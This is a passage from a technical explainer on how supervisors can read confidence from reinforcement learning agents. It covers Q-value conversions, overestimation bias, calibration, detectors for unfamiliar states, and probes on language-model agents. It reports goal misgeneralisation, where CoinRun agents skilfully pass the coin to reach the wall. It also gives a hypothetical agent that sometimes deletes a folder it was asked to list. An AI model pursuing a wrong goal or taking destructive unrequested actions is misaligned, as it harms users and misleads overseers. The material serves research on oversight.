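The methods reach that figure for different reasons. The count still includes the failures from early training, and 30 failures followed by 270 successes would give exactly 90%. The conversion gives lower percentages for longer paths. The settled Q-values for the three actions are roughly 0.6 to 0.7, which the formula turns into 90% to 93%. The success table's figure is probably lowered by agents that rarely took one of the paths and so have barely updated its values. If this is right, the methods agree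 at the end partly because their different errors happen to be similar in size in a building with three-move paths. With γ = 0.9 and paths of 20 moves, the conversion would drop to around 50% and the methods would no longer agree.

A better test would be to freeze the agent during training, make it take each action many times from the same state, and count how often it then completes the task. This gives the current policy's success rate, excluding failures from earlier in training. The supervisor could then compute the calibration error of all three methods, including the stored count. This is easy in a simulator, but it can be slow with a physical robot, and it may be unacceptable for an action like walking out of the building.

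Cruz and colleagues warn about readings taken early in training, when a robot's explanation may be wrong even though it is the best the robot can give with its present knowledge. If the explanation sounds coherent, people may trust the robot more than they should.

### Tasks without a final success

Many tasks have no end at which the agent either succeeds or fails. In *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Introspection in a Non-episodic Task*, Ayala, Cruz and colleagues (2021) adapted the conversion to such tasks by replacing the final reward with the largest reward the agent can get in a single step. They trained nine agents for 50 million steps on the arcade game Space Invaders.

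At the end of training, the average Q-values for the six possible actions at the start of the game ranged from 6.85 to 7.15, and the converted probabilities ranged from 0.678 to 0.688. Ayala and colleagues concede that this one-percentage-point difference is too small to explain why the agent chose one action over another. They guess that the agent can clear the swarm whichever action it starts with, which would make this another case of indifference.

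The level is as hard to interpret as the differences. All nine agents learned to destroy the swarm, so 68% is a strange estimate of their chance of doing so. These figures also imply a maximum reward of 30, the points for a ship in the top row, although a bonus ship that sometimes appears is worth 200. With 200 in the formula, the same Q-values would give 27% to 28%. In a game with continuing rewards, a Q-value adds up many of them, and comparing that sum with the largest single reward doesn't give the probability of any particular event. If γ is 0.9, an agent that collects the maximum reward on every step has a Q-value of 10 times that reward, and the formula clips the result to 100%.

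Negative Q-values cause a different difficulty, because they have no logarithm. Schroeter, Cruz and Wermter (2022), in *Introspection-based Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Episodic and Non-episodic Scenarios*, met this with a simulated drone that searches a 40-metre square for a mailbox, with penalties for taking too long or trying to leave the square. Their solution is to rescale the Q-values in each state before converting them:

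Q_norm = (Q − Q_min) × (R − b) / (Q_max − Q_min),

where Q_min and Q_max are the lowest and highest Q-values observed in that state, and b is a small constant. From a spot near the bottom-right corner, the drone could then explain that it went left because this had a 97% probability of success, against 88% for going right. The order makes sense, since the mailbox is more likely to lie to the left.

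But rescaled values only measure the agent's preference among the actions in one state. They no longer show whether the agent expects a good outcome, which is the information a supervisor most needs. Suppose that the Q-values observed in a state run from −90 to −80, so that the agent expects a heavy penalty whatever it does. Rescaling turns −80 into nearly R, which the formula converts to a probability of almost 100%. Schroeter and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can show high probabilities of success even when it has failed to learn the task.

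### Why learned Q-values tend to be too high

Any readout computed from Q-values also inherits their errors, including a tendency to be too high. The Q-learning update uses the highest estimated value in the next state, and if the estimates are noisy, the highest one is likely to be an overestimate.

Suppose three actions are each truly worth 0.8, and each estimate is independently 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low with equal probability. Each estimate is right on average, but the maximum of the three is 0.9 unless all three are too low, which happens one time in eight. The average maximum is therefore ⅞ × 0.9 + ⅛ × 0.7 = 0.875, which is 0.075 too high. With ten actions, the average maximum would be almost 0.9. *ADDQ* (2025) uses a result for a simple one-decision problem to prove a lower limit on this bias, and the limit rises with reward noise and the number of actions.

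The update then passes the inflated value back to the previous state, where it becomes part of another estimate and another maximum. Even without further updates, a supervisor sees the estimate most likely to be inflated if the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value.

Thrun and Schwartz first identified this overestimation bias in agents that store their values in tables, according to *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026). In 2010 van Hasselt proposed double Q-learning as a remedy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that van Hasselt, Guez and Silver showed in 2016 that the deep Q-network, an agent that learns Atari games from the screen, could overestimate its values substantially.

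Double Q-learning keeps two sets of Q-values that learn from different experiences. One set picks the best-looking action in the next state, and the other supplies its value. In the example with three equal actions, the errors in an independent second set don't depend on which action the first set picked, so its value for that action averages 0.8 and the bias is gone. When the actions differ in value, double Q-learning can underestimate instead. The review of earlier work in *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026) includes a method designed to reduce this underestimation.

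Double DQN, the version that van Hasselt, Guez and Silver made for neural networks, trains only one network and uses an older copy of it for the second estimate. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) point out that the copy's errors resemble those of the original, so some overestimation remains. Their method trains two sets of Q-values, each on its own samples of experience, and uses each set to evaluate the actions selected with the other. It reduced overestimation further and scored higher than Double DQN on 47 of 57 Atari games. Other current methods take the lower of two estimates or combine more than two. The bias is therefore smaller in a well-designed agent today than in the agents of 2016, but a supervisor can't assume that it is zero, or even that it is still toward overestimation.

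Nagarajan and colleagues also show how to check for overestimation by letting the agent play whole episodes and comparing its Q-values with the total discounted reward it then collects. If the Q-values are higher on average, the agent overestimates. This check works for any agent whose episodes are practical to run to the end.

Of the three methods for predicting success, counting is free of this bias because it uses no Q-values. The success table avoids taking a maximum over its own estimates, since the Q-values determine the next action and the table only supplies that action's value. This resembles double Q-learning, but both tables learn from the same trips, so they may share errors. The conversion from Q-values is exposed to the whole bias but reduces its effect. A Q-value that is double its correct value raises the estimated chance of success by 15 percentage points, up to the limit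 of 100%.

### Bellman calibration

If an agent's value estimates rank situations in roughly the right order but are on the wrong scale, it may be possible to correct them without retraining the agent. *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2025) presents a method for doing this in offline learning, which estimates how well a policy would do from a fixed set of recorded experience, often collected by a different policy.

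The outcome of a long-term prediction may be far away or missing from the data, so they compare the prediction with a one-step target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted prediction for the next state. A value function v, which predicts the future reward from each state, is Bellman calibrated if

v(S) = average of [ R + γ v(S′) ] over all states with the same predicted value v(S).

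Here S is a state, R the reward that follows and S′ the next state. If a group of states all have a predicted value of 0.8 but their one-step targets average 0.6, the prediction is too high for that group.

The correction sorts states into bins by their original prediction and replaces each prediction with the average target in its bin. This changes the predictions for the next states, and therefore the targets, so the method recomputes the averages until the values settle. A variant called isotonic calibration chooses the bins from the data and never gives a lower corrected prediction to a state with a higher original one.

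Recalibration can correct the scale of an agent's predictions but can't supply information the agent lacks. Suppose the agent predicts 0.5 for two equally common kinds of state whose true values are 0.2 and 0.8. The average is right, so recalibration changes nothing, but each prediction is still off by 0.3. Van der Laan and Kallus call their calibration condition necessary but weak for this reason. They prove that the error in the predicted values is at most a constant times the sum of the calibration error and the error that would remain after the best possible relabelling of the original predictions. The constant is at least 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for a discount factor of 0.99, so even a small calibration error can allow a large error in value.

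The guarantees hold only if the recorded data cover the situations that the policy would get into, and the data for the correction are separate from the data that trained the estimator. When a different policy collected the data, the method also needs a good estimate of either how the two policies' action probabilities differ or the average one-step target. Unlike many earlier guarantees, these do not require the original estimator to be able to represent the true values.

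The most restrictive assumption for an agent that is still learning is that the policy stays fixed, because each update can make the correction out of date. This is part of the wider problem of comparing checkpoints. The result is also an expected reward, not a probability of success. The success flag could be used as the reward, but the theory only holds for a discount factor below 1, and the error bound gets weaker as the factor approaches 1.

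In simulations, the method worked well when scale was the main problem. Correcting a value estimator trained for only four rounds lowered its mean squared error by about 22%. In another test, the reward was simply rescaled after training, and a correction fitted to just 100 recent samples lowered the error by 37%. Rescaling is the kind of change this method handles best.

The results on a standard benchmark with a simulated hopping robot were more modest. For a reasonably well-trained set of Q-values, the best version of the method reduced the calibration error to about 78% of its original level. The mean squared gap between individual Q-values and their one-step targets barely changed (100.2% of the original), and the error in the estimated value of whole policies fell only to 97.8%. The Q-values became more consistent on average but almost no more accurate. Two simpler versions of the correction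 made the calibration worse.

*Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2026) reports larger gains, but for a different quantity. Its method corrects occupancy ratios, not Q-values. An occupancy ratio is how much more often the policy would visit a situation than that situation appears in the recorded data. Weighting the recorded rewards by these ratios gives an estimate of the policy's average reward. On D4RL, a public collection of recorded runs by simulated robots, the correction cut the average error in the estimated value of a policy from 2.99 to 0.710. On a version of CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the error fell from 0.176 to 0.110.

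The averages cover four estimators, and the correction increased the error of the one that had been most accurate. On D4RL, its average error rose from 0.465 to 1.03, and on CartPole its error rose from 0.123 to 0.133. Its uncorrected error on D4RL was also lower than the corrected average of 0.710 for all four estimators. The correction seems most useful for improving a poor estimator, but without true values to compare with, it may be hard to tell whether an estimator is poor.

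The correction's effect also depended on coverage. It reduced the error on D4RL by 75% to 81% when the weighted data amounted to a fair number of effective samples, but the error rose by 17% when there were few. All these figures concern the average reward of a whole policy. A supervisor assessing one action in an unusual state will often have even less data.

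## Detecting situations the agent has not learned

A supervisor cannot tell from Q-values or action probabilities how much experience they are based on. An estimate of epistemic uncertainty is a separate number that should be large where the agent has little experience and shrink as it gains more. Researchers usually test such an estimate by mixing familiar and unfamiliar situations and computing the AUROC, with the unfamiliar ones as the positive cases. The result depends heavily on what they count as unfamiliar, which ranges from a new level of a game to a broken sensor.

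### Counting visits

The most direct method is to count how often the agent has taken each action in each state. If the half-trained corridor robot had gone down A only twice, the supervisor could see from the count that the robot's low estimate for A is unreliable.

Counting visits to each state only works when the same states recur. Sherstan and colleagues suggest learning the count as the agent learns values, by running its usual update with a constant signal in place of the reward. Suppose the estimates start at 0, the signal is always 1, future signals are ignored, and each update moves the estimate a tenth of the way to 1. The estimate is then 0.65 after 10 visits and 0.995 after 50, so it separates new states from familiar ones but is almost the same after 50 visits as after 5,000.

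A neural network can learn this signal for camera images too, but it will tend to give a high count to any image that resembles familiar ones, even if it differs in an important detail. Every method in this section that relies on a neural network can fail in the same way.

### Disagreement between several networks

An ensemble is a set of networks that learn the same task separately. The networks start from different random weights, so at first their Q-values differ everywhere. Each then trains on its own random sample of the agent's experience. The same rewards move all the networks towards the same values in states the agent visits often, but the initial differences remain in states it rarely visits. *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper on learning from recorded data, describes this pattern and notes that a simple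 ensemble takes a lot of computation.

The usual measure is the standard deviation of the networks' Q-values for one action. Suppose five networks give the following values for two actions.

| | Five Q-values | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0.70, 0.72, 0.69, 0.71, 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| Action 2 | 0.2, 0.9, 0.5, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.24 |

The averages are fairly close, but the networks' estimates differ about 24 times as much for the second action. An agent with only the fourth network would estimate 0.71 for the first action and 0.8 for the second, so it would choose the second.

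The standard deviation is still not a margin of error, because all five networks can share a mistake. For example, the overestimation bias that comes from taking a maximum can lead them to agree on 0.70 when the true value is 0.4. Disagreement can also have causes other than inexperience. *BCPPO* (2026), which trains an ensemble to predict an action's future cost, warns that disagreement may come from limited coverage or unstable training, and does not prove an action unsafe.

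Networks can also agree where they have no data. In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) trained ten networks to fit a curve through clusters of points with gaps between them. The networks' disagreement collapsed in the gaps as well as at the points. For a learning agent, this would mean high confidence in situations between the ones it has seen.

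Their remedy adds a fixed random function g to each network's trainable part f, so that its prediction is

prediction = f(x, z) + g(x, z), where z is the number of the network.

Training pushes this sum towards the observed result y, so at the data points f learns to equal y − g, which cancels the random function g. Away from the data, nothing forces f to cancel g, so the predictions still differ between values of z. The programmer chooses how quickly g varies, which determines how far from the data uncertainty returns. With a suitable g, uncertainty remained in the gaps between data points and grew with distance from the data. Uncertainty in a new situation therefore depends partly on the programmer's choice of g, just as preference depends on temperature.

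Applying this to Q-values causes a further problem, because each update uses the network's own estimate for the next state. Rearranging the update shows that f then learns from an altered reward,

r + γ g(s′, a′, z) − g(s, a, z),

so the random function acts as noise in the reward, and later updates spread that noise to other states. Diaz-Bone and colleagues therefore train separate networks for the ordinary value, for cancelling g, and for passing uncertainty back from later states. They tested this on a simulated cart that has to swing a pole upright, using a policy from partway through training. Unfamiliar states were those the policy rarely visited. Compared with the ordinary update, the separated version was better at identifying these states, and its uncertainty tracked the actual error in the values more closely.

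### Dropout at decision time

Dropout switches off random units in a network during each training step, and was originally meant to stop the network from memorising its data. To estimate uncertainty, a programmer leaves dropout on when the agent acts, runs the same observation through the network many times, and measures how much the outputs vary. A variant called DropConnect switches off individual connections instead of units. *When to ASK* (2026) applies dropout to an agent's action probabilities and describes the result as an implicit ensemble that needs no extra parameters.

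*Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026), a paper on running electricity networks, explains that dropout perturbs a single network around one solution, while an ensemble can hold several different solutions. If two quite different value functions fit the agent's experience equally well, separately trained networks may find both, whereas dropout explores variations close to the one its single network found.

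The size of the spread also depends on the dropout rate. Suppose that a Q-value of 0.70 is the sum of 100 contributions of 0.007 each, and that dropout removes each one with a probability of 10% and scales up the rest to keep the average at 0.70. The standard deviation is then 0.023. At a dropout rate of 50%, it is 0.07. Neither calculation uses the number of trips behind the estimate, so more experience can only reduce the spread by changing the weights. More experience often does reduce the spread in a large network, but tests have to confirm this.

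### Learning to predict the error

Another approach trains a second predictor to estimate how wrong the first one will be. Sherstan and colleagues propose using the agent's squared update error as its signal. The weakness is that chance also causes errors, as with the wall that keeps changing colour in their grid world, so the estimate mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

A target without any randomness avoids the mixture. In the method of Diaz-Bone and colleagues, the network that learns to cancel the fixed function g has such a target, because g always gives the same output for the same state and action. The network's remaining error is |f + g|, where f now stands for the cancelling network alone. This error should approach zero with enough visits, even if the rewards are random, and they use it as a measure of novelty.

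Other detectors try to reproduce the agent's observations or actions and treat a large error as a sign of unfamiliarity. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) does this with a diffusion model, a type of network that learns to restore data corrupted by noise. In one of its tests, the unfamiliar actions were made by adding random noise to recorded ones. The AUROC rose to 1.0 at the highest noise level, but such large disturbances are easy to detect.

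### Why a distribution over returns measures chance

Some agents learn a distribution of possible returns for each action, where a return is the discounted total of future rewards. The distribution describes how results would vary if the agent repeated the action many times. This variation is aleatoric uncertainty, which doesn't disappear with practice, so a wide distribution doesn't by itself show that the agent has low confidence.

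The five networks in the example can show the difference. Suppose that each number is an estimated probability of getting an immediate reward of 1, with 0 otherwise. The variance of the reward then splits into two parts:

total variance = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p across the networks.

The average of p(1 − p) is the variance due to chance, and the variance of p is the variance due to disagreement between the networks. Disagreement contributes 0.0001 of the total variance of 0.208 for action 1, and 0.06 of the total of 0.24 for action 2. The standard deviations of the reward are 0.46 and 0.49, so the two distributions look almost equally wide, although the networks have learned much less about action 2. If many more tries brought p to 0.6 in all five networks for action 2, the disagreement would vanish, but the total variance would still be 0.24.

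A single distributional network estimates how much returns vary by chance, but it doesn't measure disagreement between predictions. For an action the agent has never tried, the network's predicted distribution depends on its initial weights and on what it learned about similar actions, and can easily be narrow. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* combines return distributions with both dropout and an ensemble to measure chance and disagreement separately.

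In practice, learned return distributions may not even measure chance well. Prasad (2026), in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, audited agents trained with three common distributional methods on three small Atari-style games, across 33 training runs. He looked for states where the learned distributions implied a risk trade-off between the two best actions, so a cautious agent and a bold one might choose differently. He then restarted the simulator from such states, forced each action 2,000 times, and compared the actual returns with the predictions.

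The simulations contradicted 40% to 95% of the strongest implied trade-offs, depending on the game and method. For one of the methods, Prasad could not confirm a single trade-off in 735 states. Shuffling the predictions among the states gave almost the same refutation rate (81% against 79%), so the predictions gave no detectable information about where the risks were. The test seems sound, because it confirmed 143 of 147 cases in an artificial corridor with real gambles of known size.

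The corridor results also limit the conclusion, because spurious spread may matter less where true risks are large. In the corridor, the networks learned the risks well, with a correlation of 0.92 between predicted and true trade-offs, while the games seem to contain few real trade-offs of this kind. But ensembling did not fix the problem, and Prasad notes that the learned spread tends to mix chance with lack of experience, so a supervisor can't treat it as a measure of either one alone.

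### Policy entropy on CoinRun

Another method, which takes less computation, is to reuse the entropy of the action probabilities. An untrained policy spreads its probability almost evenly across actions, and training usually concentrates it on fewer of them. If training did this only in situations the agent has practised, high entropy would indicate unfamiliar ones. Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, using CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent jumps over obstacles and avoids enemies to reach a coin at the far right. A program generates the levels, and the agent receives a small colour image at each step.

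Sedlmeier and colleagues ran the whole experiment 40 times with different levels. Each time, they trained an agent for 2.5 million steps on just four levels, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common method that learns the policy directly and limits how far each update can change it. Only 8 of the 40 policies passed the performance check, which required the average return to converge near the maximum of 10. The researchers dropped the other 32, as someone choosing an agent to deploy would.

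Familiar states came from further play on the agent's own four levels, and unfamiliar states from play on newly generated ones. The test set for each agent held about 20,000 states, half of each kind. The researchers computed the entropy for each agent with both the trained policy and a snapshot saved after the first of 150 updates. They also tested three detectors that used only the images. One was an autoencoder, which compresses an image and tries to reconstruct it, and the other two learned to separate real images from artificial outliers.

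| Detector | Median AUROC over 8 agents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy after the first update | 0.74 | 0.71 to 0.78 |
| Entropy of the trained policy | 0.63 | 0.52 to 0.76 |
| Autoencoder | 0.65 | |
| Outlier detector with one generator | 0.69 | |
| Outlier detector with several generators | 0.65 | |

According to the abstract, the method "reliably detects unencountered states", but the discussion shows that this refers to the snapshot after the first update. The trained policy's performance is described as "not reliable" in the results section, and in the worst case it was barely better than chance. The trained policy's result is the one that matters to a supervisor, because that policy would be choosing the actions.

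Entropy fell during training, as Sedlmeier and colleagues had expected. But the trained policy's low AUROC means that its entropy was also low in many states from new levels. Training evidently lowered the policy's entropy in general, and much of that drop carried over to levels it had never played. So training does not lower entropy only where the agent has learned, at least for these agents.

The snapshot's better result is hard to attribute to what the agent had learned, because after one update the agent had used less than 1% of its training and could hardly play the game. Sedlmeier and colleagues suggest that the early network responds to general features of the images, while later training concentrates on features that help to earn reward. If so, the snapshot's action probabilities reflect what the images look like. They might, for example, distinguish the backgrounds of the four training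 levels from other backgrounds without indicating whether the agent can handle a new level.

The labels are also a problem, because every state from a new level counted as unfamiliar, even if the agent knew what to do there. A policy that has learned to jump over pits should be confident at a new pit, but its confidence would count as a mistake in this test. Sedlmeier and colleagues leave open how entropy behaves in a policy that handles new levels well. Distinguishing unseen states that the agent can handle from those it can't would be much more useful than detecting new levels.

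### Failures in altered physics and images

In *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) partly avoid this problem by testing only situations that make the trained agent fail. They changed physical settings such as gravity, mass and length in two simple balancing tasks, and corrupted the images in the video game Pong. A detector had to distinguish the altered versions from the original using the spread of outputs from dropout, DropConnect or an ensemble.

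The best result was an AUROC of 0.993, which an ensemble reached in one of five trials on CartPole with a pole four times as long as in training. The ensemble's average was 0.883, and DropConnect averaged 0.880 on the same version. The ensemble was more consistent, but the averages are too close to show that it was better at detecting this change.

On Pendulum, where the agent swings up a hinged pole, the ensemble's best score was only 0.619. Dropout reached 0.727, but on different alterations, so these scores aren't directly comparable either. The Pong results are easier to compare. The ensemble scored 0.910 and DropConnect 0.707 with one level of motion blur, but DropConnect was slightly ahead with moderate random noise, at 0.699 against 0.647. The type of change seems to matter as much as the choice of detector.

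### Rare states and changed rules

An agent can meet a state it has rarely visited, as when a robot slides onto an unfamiliar part of the floor. It can also meet familiar-looking states in a world that now works differently, as may happen when a robot's wheels lose their grip. Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) test these cases separately in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*. Their detector models transitions from one state to the next, using five autoencoders that learn to reconstruct the next state given the current one. It raises an alarm when all five reconstruction errors are large compared with errors recorded in the training environment.

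They compared it with several earlier detectors, including one that applies dropout to the agent's value estimates. To test rare states, they compared frequently visited states with predictable transitions to rarely visited states with unpredictable transitions. To test changed rules, they altered settings such as gravity, wind and motor strength. The table gives the AUROC for each.

| Environment | Rare states: value dropout | Rare states: transition model | Changed settings: value dropout | Changed settings: transition model |
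|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 0.850 | 0.852 | 0.583 | 0.714 |
| Ant | 0.877 | 0.936 | 0.376 | 0.860 |
| Pendulum | 0.823 | 0.797 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| CartPole | 0.755 | 0.771 | 0.669 | 0.737 |

Value dropout did nearly as well as the transition model on rare states, and better on Pendulum, but it did much worse when the settings were changed. In Ant, which simulates a four-legged robot, its AUROC of 0.376 means its uncertainty was usually higher in the normal world than in the altered one. This makes sense because a value network's uncertainty depends on the state and action it receives. If gravity changes but the robot's position looks normal, nothing in the network's input shows that its estimate no longer applies.

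Prashant and colleagues claim a guaranteed detection rate, which seems too strong. They set the alarm threshold using only transitions from the training environment. This can control how often familiar transitions trigger a false alarm, but it can't guarantee that the detector will catch every possible change, since a change might be too slight to produce larger errors. Their measured scores of 0.70 to 0.86 for changed settings are a better guide to the detector's performance.

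*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on one trained agent in LunarLander, where the agent lands a small spacecraft. The paper tested nine faults, including noisy or delayed sensors, a stuck engine control, and movements that were suddenly larger than normal. Each fault had 20 test flights, and every step after the fault began counted as unfamiliar. The table shows results for three of the detectors, averaged over the nine faults. The false alarm rate is measured at a threshold that catches 95% of faulty steps.

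| Detector | AUROC | False alarm rate | Steps before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of an ensemble that predicts the next state | 0.874 | 38% | 272 |
| Statistics of recent observations | 0.839 | 38% | 49 |
| Disagreement within an ensemble that predicts the next state | 0.720 | 64% | 132 |

The two ensembles predict states, not Q-values, so these figures don't directly measure disagreement about an action's value. They do show why disagreement can miss a fault. Measuring disagreement only compares the predictions with one another, while the better-ranking detector compares them with what happened. However, a program can compute disagreement before the agent acts, but has to wait until afterwards to compute a prediction error.

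The detector with the highest AUROC was also very slow to raise an alarm, with an average delay of 272 steps. Only 334 steps remained after each fault began, and flights without an alarm counted as 334, so the detector often gave little or no warning. Mittag and colleagues set its threshold at the highest error seen in normal test flights, which prevents most false alarms but misses many faults. The delay and the false alarm rate in the table therefore come from different thresholds.

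Mittag and colleagues also found a flaw in the usual test. Many detectors' outputs drift during a flight even when nothing is wrong, so if late faulty steps are compared with early normal ones, a detector can score well just by tracking elapsed time. One detector, which measures how fast similar flights diverge, scored 0.901 in this comparison but only 0.539, close to chance, when they compared faulty and normal flights at the same time steps. The figures in the table use this stricter comparison.

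Some faults were hard to detect even with the best detector for each. The best AUROC was 0.697 for delayed sensor readings and 0.636 for a fault that altered movement only when the main engine fired, compared with 0.999 for severe sensor noise. Success at detecting severe noise is therefore little evidence of success at detecting a subtler change. These results come from one agent in one environment, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere.

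### Goal misgeneralisation

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines goal misgeneralisation as a failure in which an agent keeps its abilities outside its training situations but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. In ordinary CoinRun, the coin is always at the far right, so going right and going to the coin earn the same reward. When the coin is somewhere else, an agent trained on these levels often jumps past it and continues skilfully to the right-hand wall.

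Such an agent can strongly prefer the wrong action. If it has learned to go right, it has no reason to be less confident when the coin is in the middle of the level. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether confidence readouts reveal the problem. They trained one agent on ordinary levels and another, the expert, on levels with the coin in random places. The first agent then played 1,000 levels with misplaced coins, and the expert chose the action whenever the first agent's confidence fell below a threshold.

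The experiment compared five readouts: the highest action probability, the probability of the chosen action, the raw network score behind each of those two probabilities, and entropy. The agent collected more coins with any of the five than without help, and the readouts did not differ significantly from one another. But asking for help equally often at random moments worked significantly better than any of them. With the readouts, the agent rarely asked when it met the misplaced coin and mostly asked at the far wall, after it had passed the coin.

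A detector for unusual images, applied to the agent's internal features, did little better. It performed about as well as asking for help at random, and its requests were unrelated to the coin's appearance. Trinh and colleagues then trained two helpers directly on the altered levels to find out what was possible. The helper given the images asked for help on 11.4% of steps with the coin in view and never without it. The helper given only the agent's internal features asked on 13.4% of steps without the coin and 6.1% of steps with it, and seemed to respond to ledges instead. This suggests that the agent's features barely represent the coin, in which case no confidence score computed from them could reflect its presence.

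It is still unknown whether an ensemble would catch the error. Trinh and colleagues didn't test one, and there seems to be no published test of ensembles on goal misgeneralisation. An ensemble might not work, because all its networks would train on levels where both goals earn the same reward. If all five learned to go right, they would agree at the misplaced coin. If one learned to value the coin instead, it might value going past it at 0.2 while the other four valued that at 0.9. The standard deviation would then be 0.28, which would be a useful warning. Different starting weights might produce such a split, but the training doesn't reward it.

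Training on more varied levels addresses the cause, because a level with the coin away from the wall shows the agent whether the coin or the wall earns the reward. Random variation may not be enough if such levels are rare. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), agents trained on randomly generated grid worlds still learned wrong goals. Methods that favour levels with high regret, where the agent earns much less than the best possible reward, were more robust, but they did not always find the policy the theory recommends.

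## Confidence in language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To turn it into an agent, a programmer lets it write commands to other software, such as a database or a search engine, and adds the software's output to the text that the model reads next. The state is all the text so far, and an action is a whole command or tool call, which can be from one to several hundred tokens long. A language-model agent has too many possible actions for anyone to list all their probabilities, unlike the CoinRun agent, which had a short fixed list of moves.

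### Choice of action and choice of wording

The model does compute a probability for each token, and the probability of a whole action is the product of these:

p(action) = p(token 1) × p(token 2, given token 1) × p(token 3, given tokens 1 and 2) × …

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses this product as one of its confidence measures. The product is a poor measure of preference between actions because there are usually several ways to write the same action.

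Suppose an agent has to list the contents of a folder. It gives a probability of 30% to the command "ls", 25% to "ls -l" and 25% to "ls -a", all of which list the contents, and 20% to a command that deletes the folder. The agent has an 80% chance of listing the contents, but its most probable command has a probability of only 30%. If further training taught it to always use "ls -l" for listing, the probability of that command would rise to 80%, but the agent would still delete the folder 20% of the time.

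The product of the token probabilities also falls as a command gets longer. If each token has a probability of 98%, a 30-token command has a probability of 55% and a 100-token command has a probability of 13%. Averaging the token probabilities removes this effect, but the average still mixes the agent's confidence in which action to take with its confidence in how to word it.

Many agents also write some reasoning before each command, which can make an uncertain choice look confident. Suppose the reasoning concludes half the time that the agent should list the folder and half the time that it should delete it, and the matching command then follows with 99% probability. Either command looks almost certain because the reasoning before it already settled the choice. To measure the agent's preference, one could generate the reasoning and command many times from the same state, without running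 any of the commands, and count how often each kind of action comes up. This requires deciding which commands count as the same action, which is the problem of duplicate commands that Baram and colleagues studied. It is much harder when the commands are long programs.

Predicted success on a single step also differs from predicted success on the whole task. If a task takes ten steps and each has an independent 95% chance of going right, the chance that all ten go right is only 60%. An agent may also have a 20% chance of completing a hard task after the best possible command, and a 90% chance of completing an easy one after a careless command that it can undo. Low confidence in the whole task therefore doesn't show which step is responsible.

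### A probe on internal activations

A probe is a small statistical model that predicts something from a network's activations, the numbers its layers compute. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) built one, the Action Representation Probe, to predict whether an agent's attempt at a task had succeeded.

1. For each command, record the activations of the model's last layer at the command's final token. This gives a list of several thousand numbers.
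2. Leave out the closing "submit" command, so that the probe can't rely on how the attempt ends, and average the lists from all the other commands.
3. Put each number on a standard scale, and reduce the average to 64 principal components. These are the 64 directions in which the attempts differ most.
4. Fit a logistic regression, which gives each of the 64 components a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability of success. A penalty keeps the weights small.
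5. Adjust the probabilities with Platt scaling, a two-parameter curve that brings them closer to the observed success rates without changing their order.

The study tested the probe on three open models that write code, with up to ten turns per task. There were about 200 tasks in a Linux command line (Bash), 1,014 database queries (SQL) and 971 Python functions. Each prediction came from a probe fitted on other tasks. The study involved no reinforcement learning, so it shows what a probe can do on a model that isn't changing.

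The table compares the probe's AUROC with that of two readouts based on token probabilities. One averages these probabilities over the attempt, and the other, Holistic Trajectory Calibration, uses 48 statistics of how they vary.

| Model and task | Tasks solved | Token average | 48 statistics | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B, Bash | 33.5% | 0.627 | 0.743 | 0.814 |
| Qwen 14B, SQL | 71.3% | 0.624 | 0.743 | 0.842 |
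| Qwen 14B, Python | 51.0% | 0.555 | 0.655 | 0.711 |
| Qwen 7B, Bash | 30.3% | 0.510 | 0.575 | 0.704 |
| Qwen 7B, SQL | 67.4% | 0.702 | 0.800 | 0.837 |
| Qwen 7B, Python | 47.3% | 0.509 | 0.684 | 0.718 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B, Bash | 22.5% | 0.482 | 0.698 | 0.650 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B, SQL | 50.0% | 0.454 | 0.726 | 0.788 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B, Python | 35.6% | 0.520 | 0.645 | 0.784 |

The token average was often close to chance, and the probe beat both alternatives in eight of the nine rows. The exception, DeepSeek on the Bash tasks, may be noise, because DeepSeek solved only about 45 of them and the AUROC therefore has a standard error of about 0.05.

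The token average sometimes had a lower calibration error than the probe. For DeepSeek on Python, its error was 0.002, compared with 0.040 for the probe. But its AUROC was only 0.520, so it probably gave nearly every attempt a probability close to the overall success rate of 36%.

The probe measures confidence in the whole task, because it averages over all the commands in a finished attempt. Mammen and colleagues suggest applying it to each command before the agent runs it, which would take a tiny fraction of the time the agent needs to write the command. The idea is reasonable, but their results don't test it. They also don't show that the activations reflect the quality of the agent's actions. A probe that had only learned to recognise easy tasks would also score well, and one attempt per task isn't enough to rule this out. Comparing good and bad attempts at the same task would be a better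 test.

### Learned values for tool calls and memories

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing Before Acting*, estimate confidence in a single step. Their target is

V(s, a) = probability that the agent completes the task if it makes tool call a in state s.

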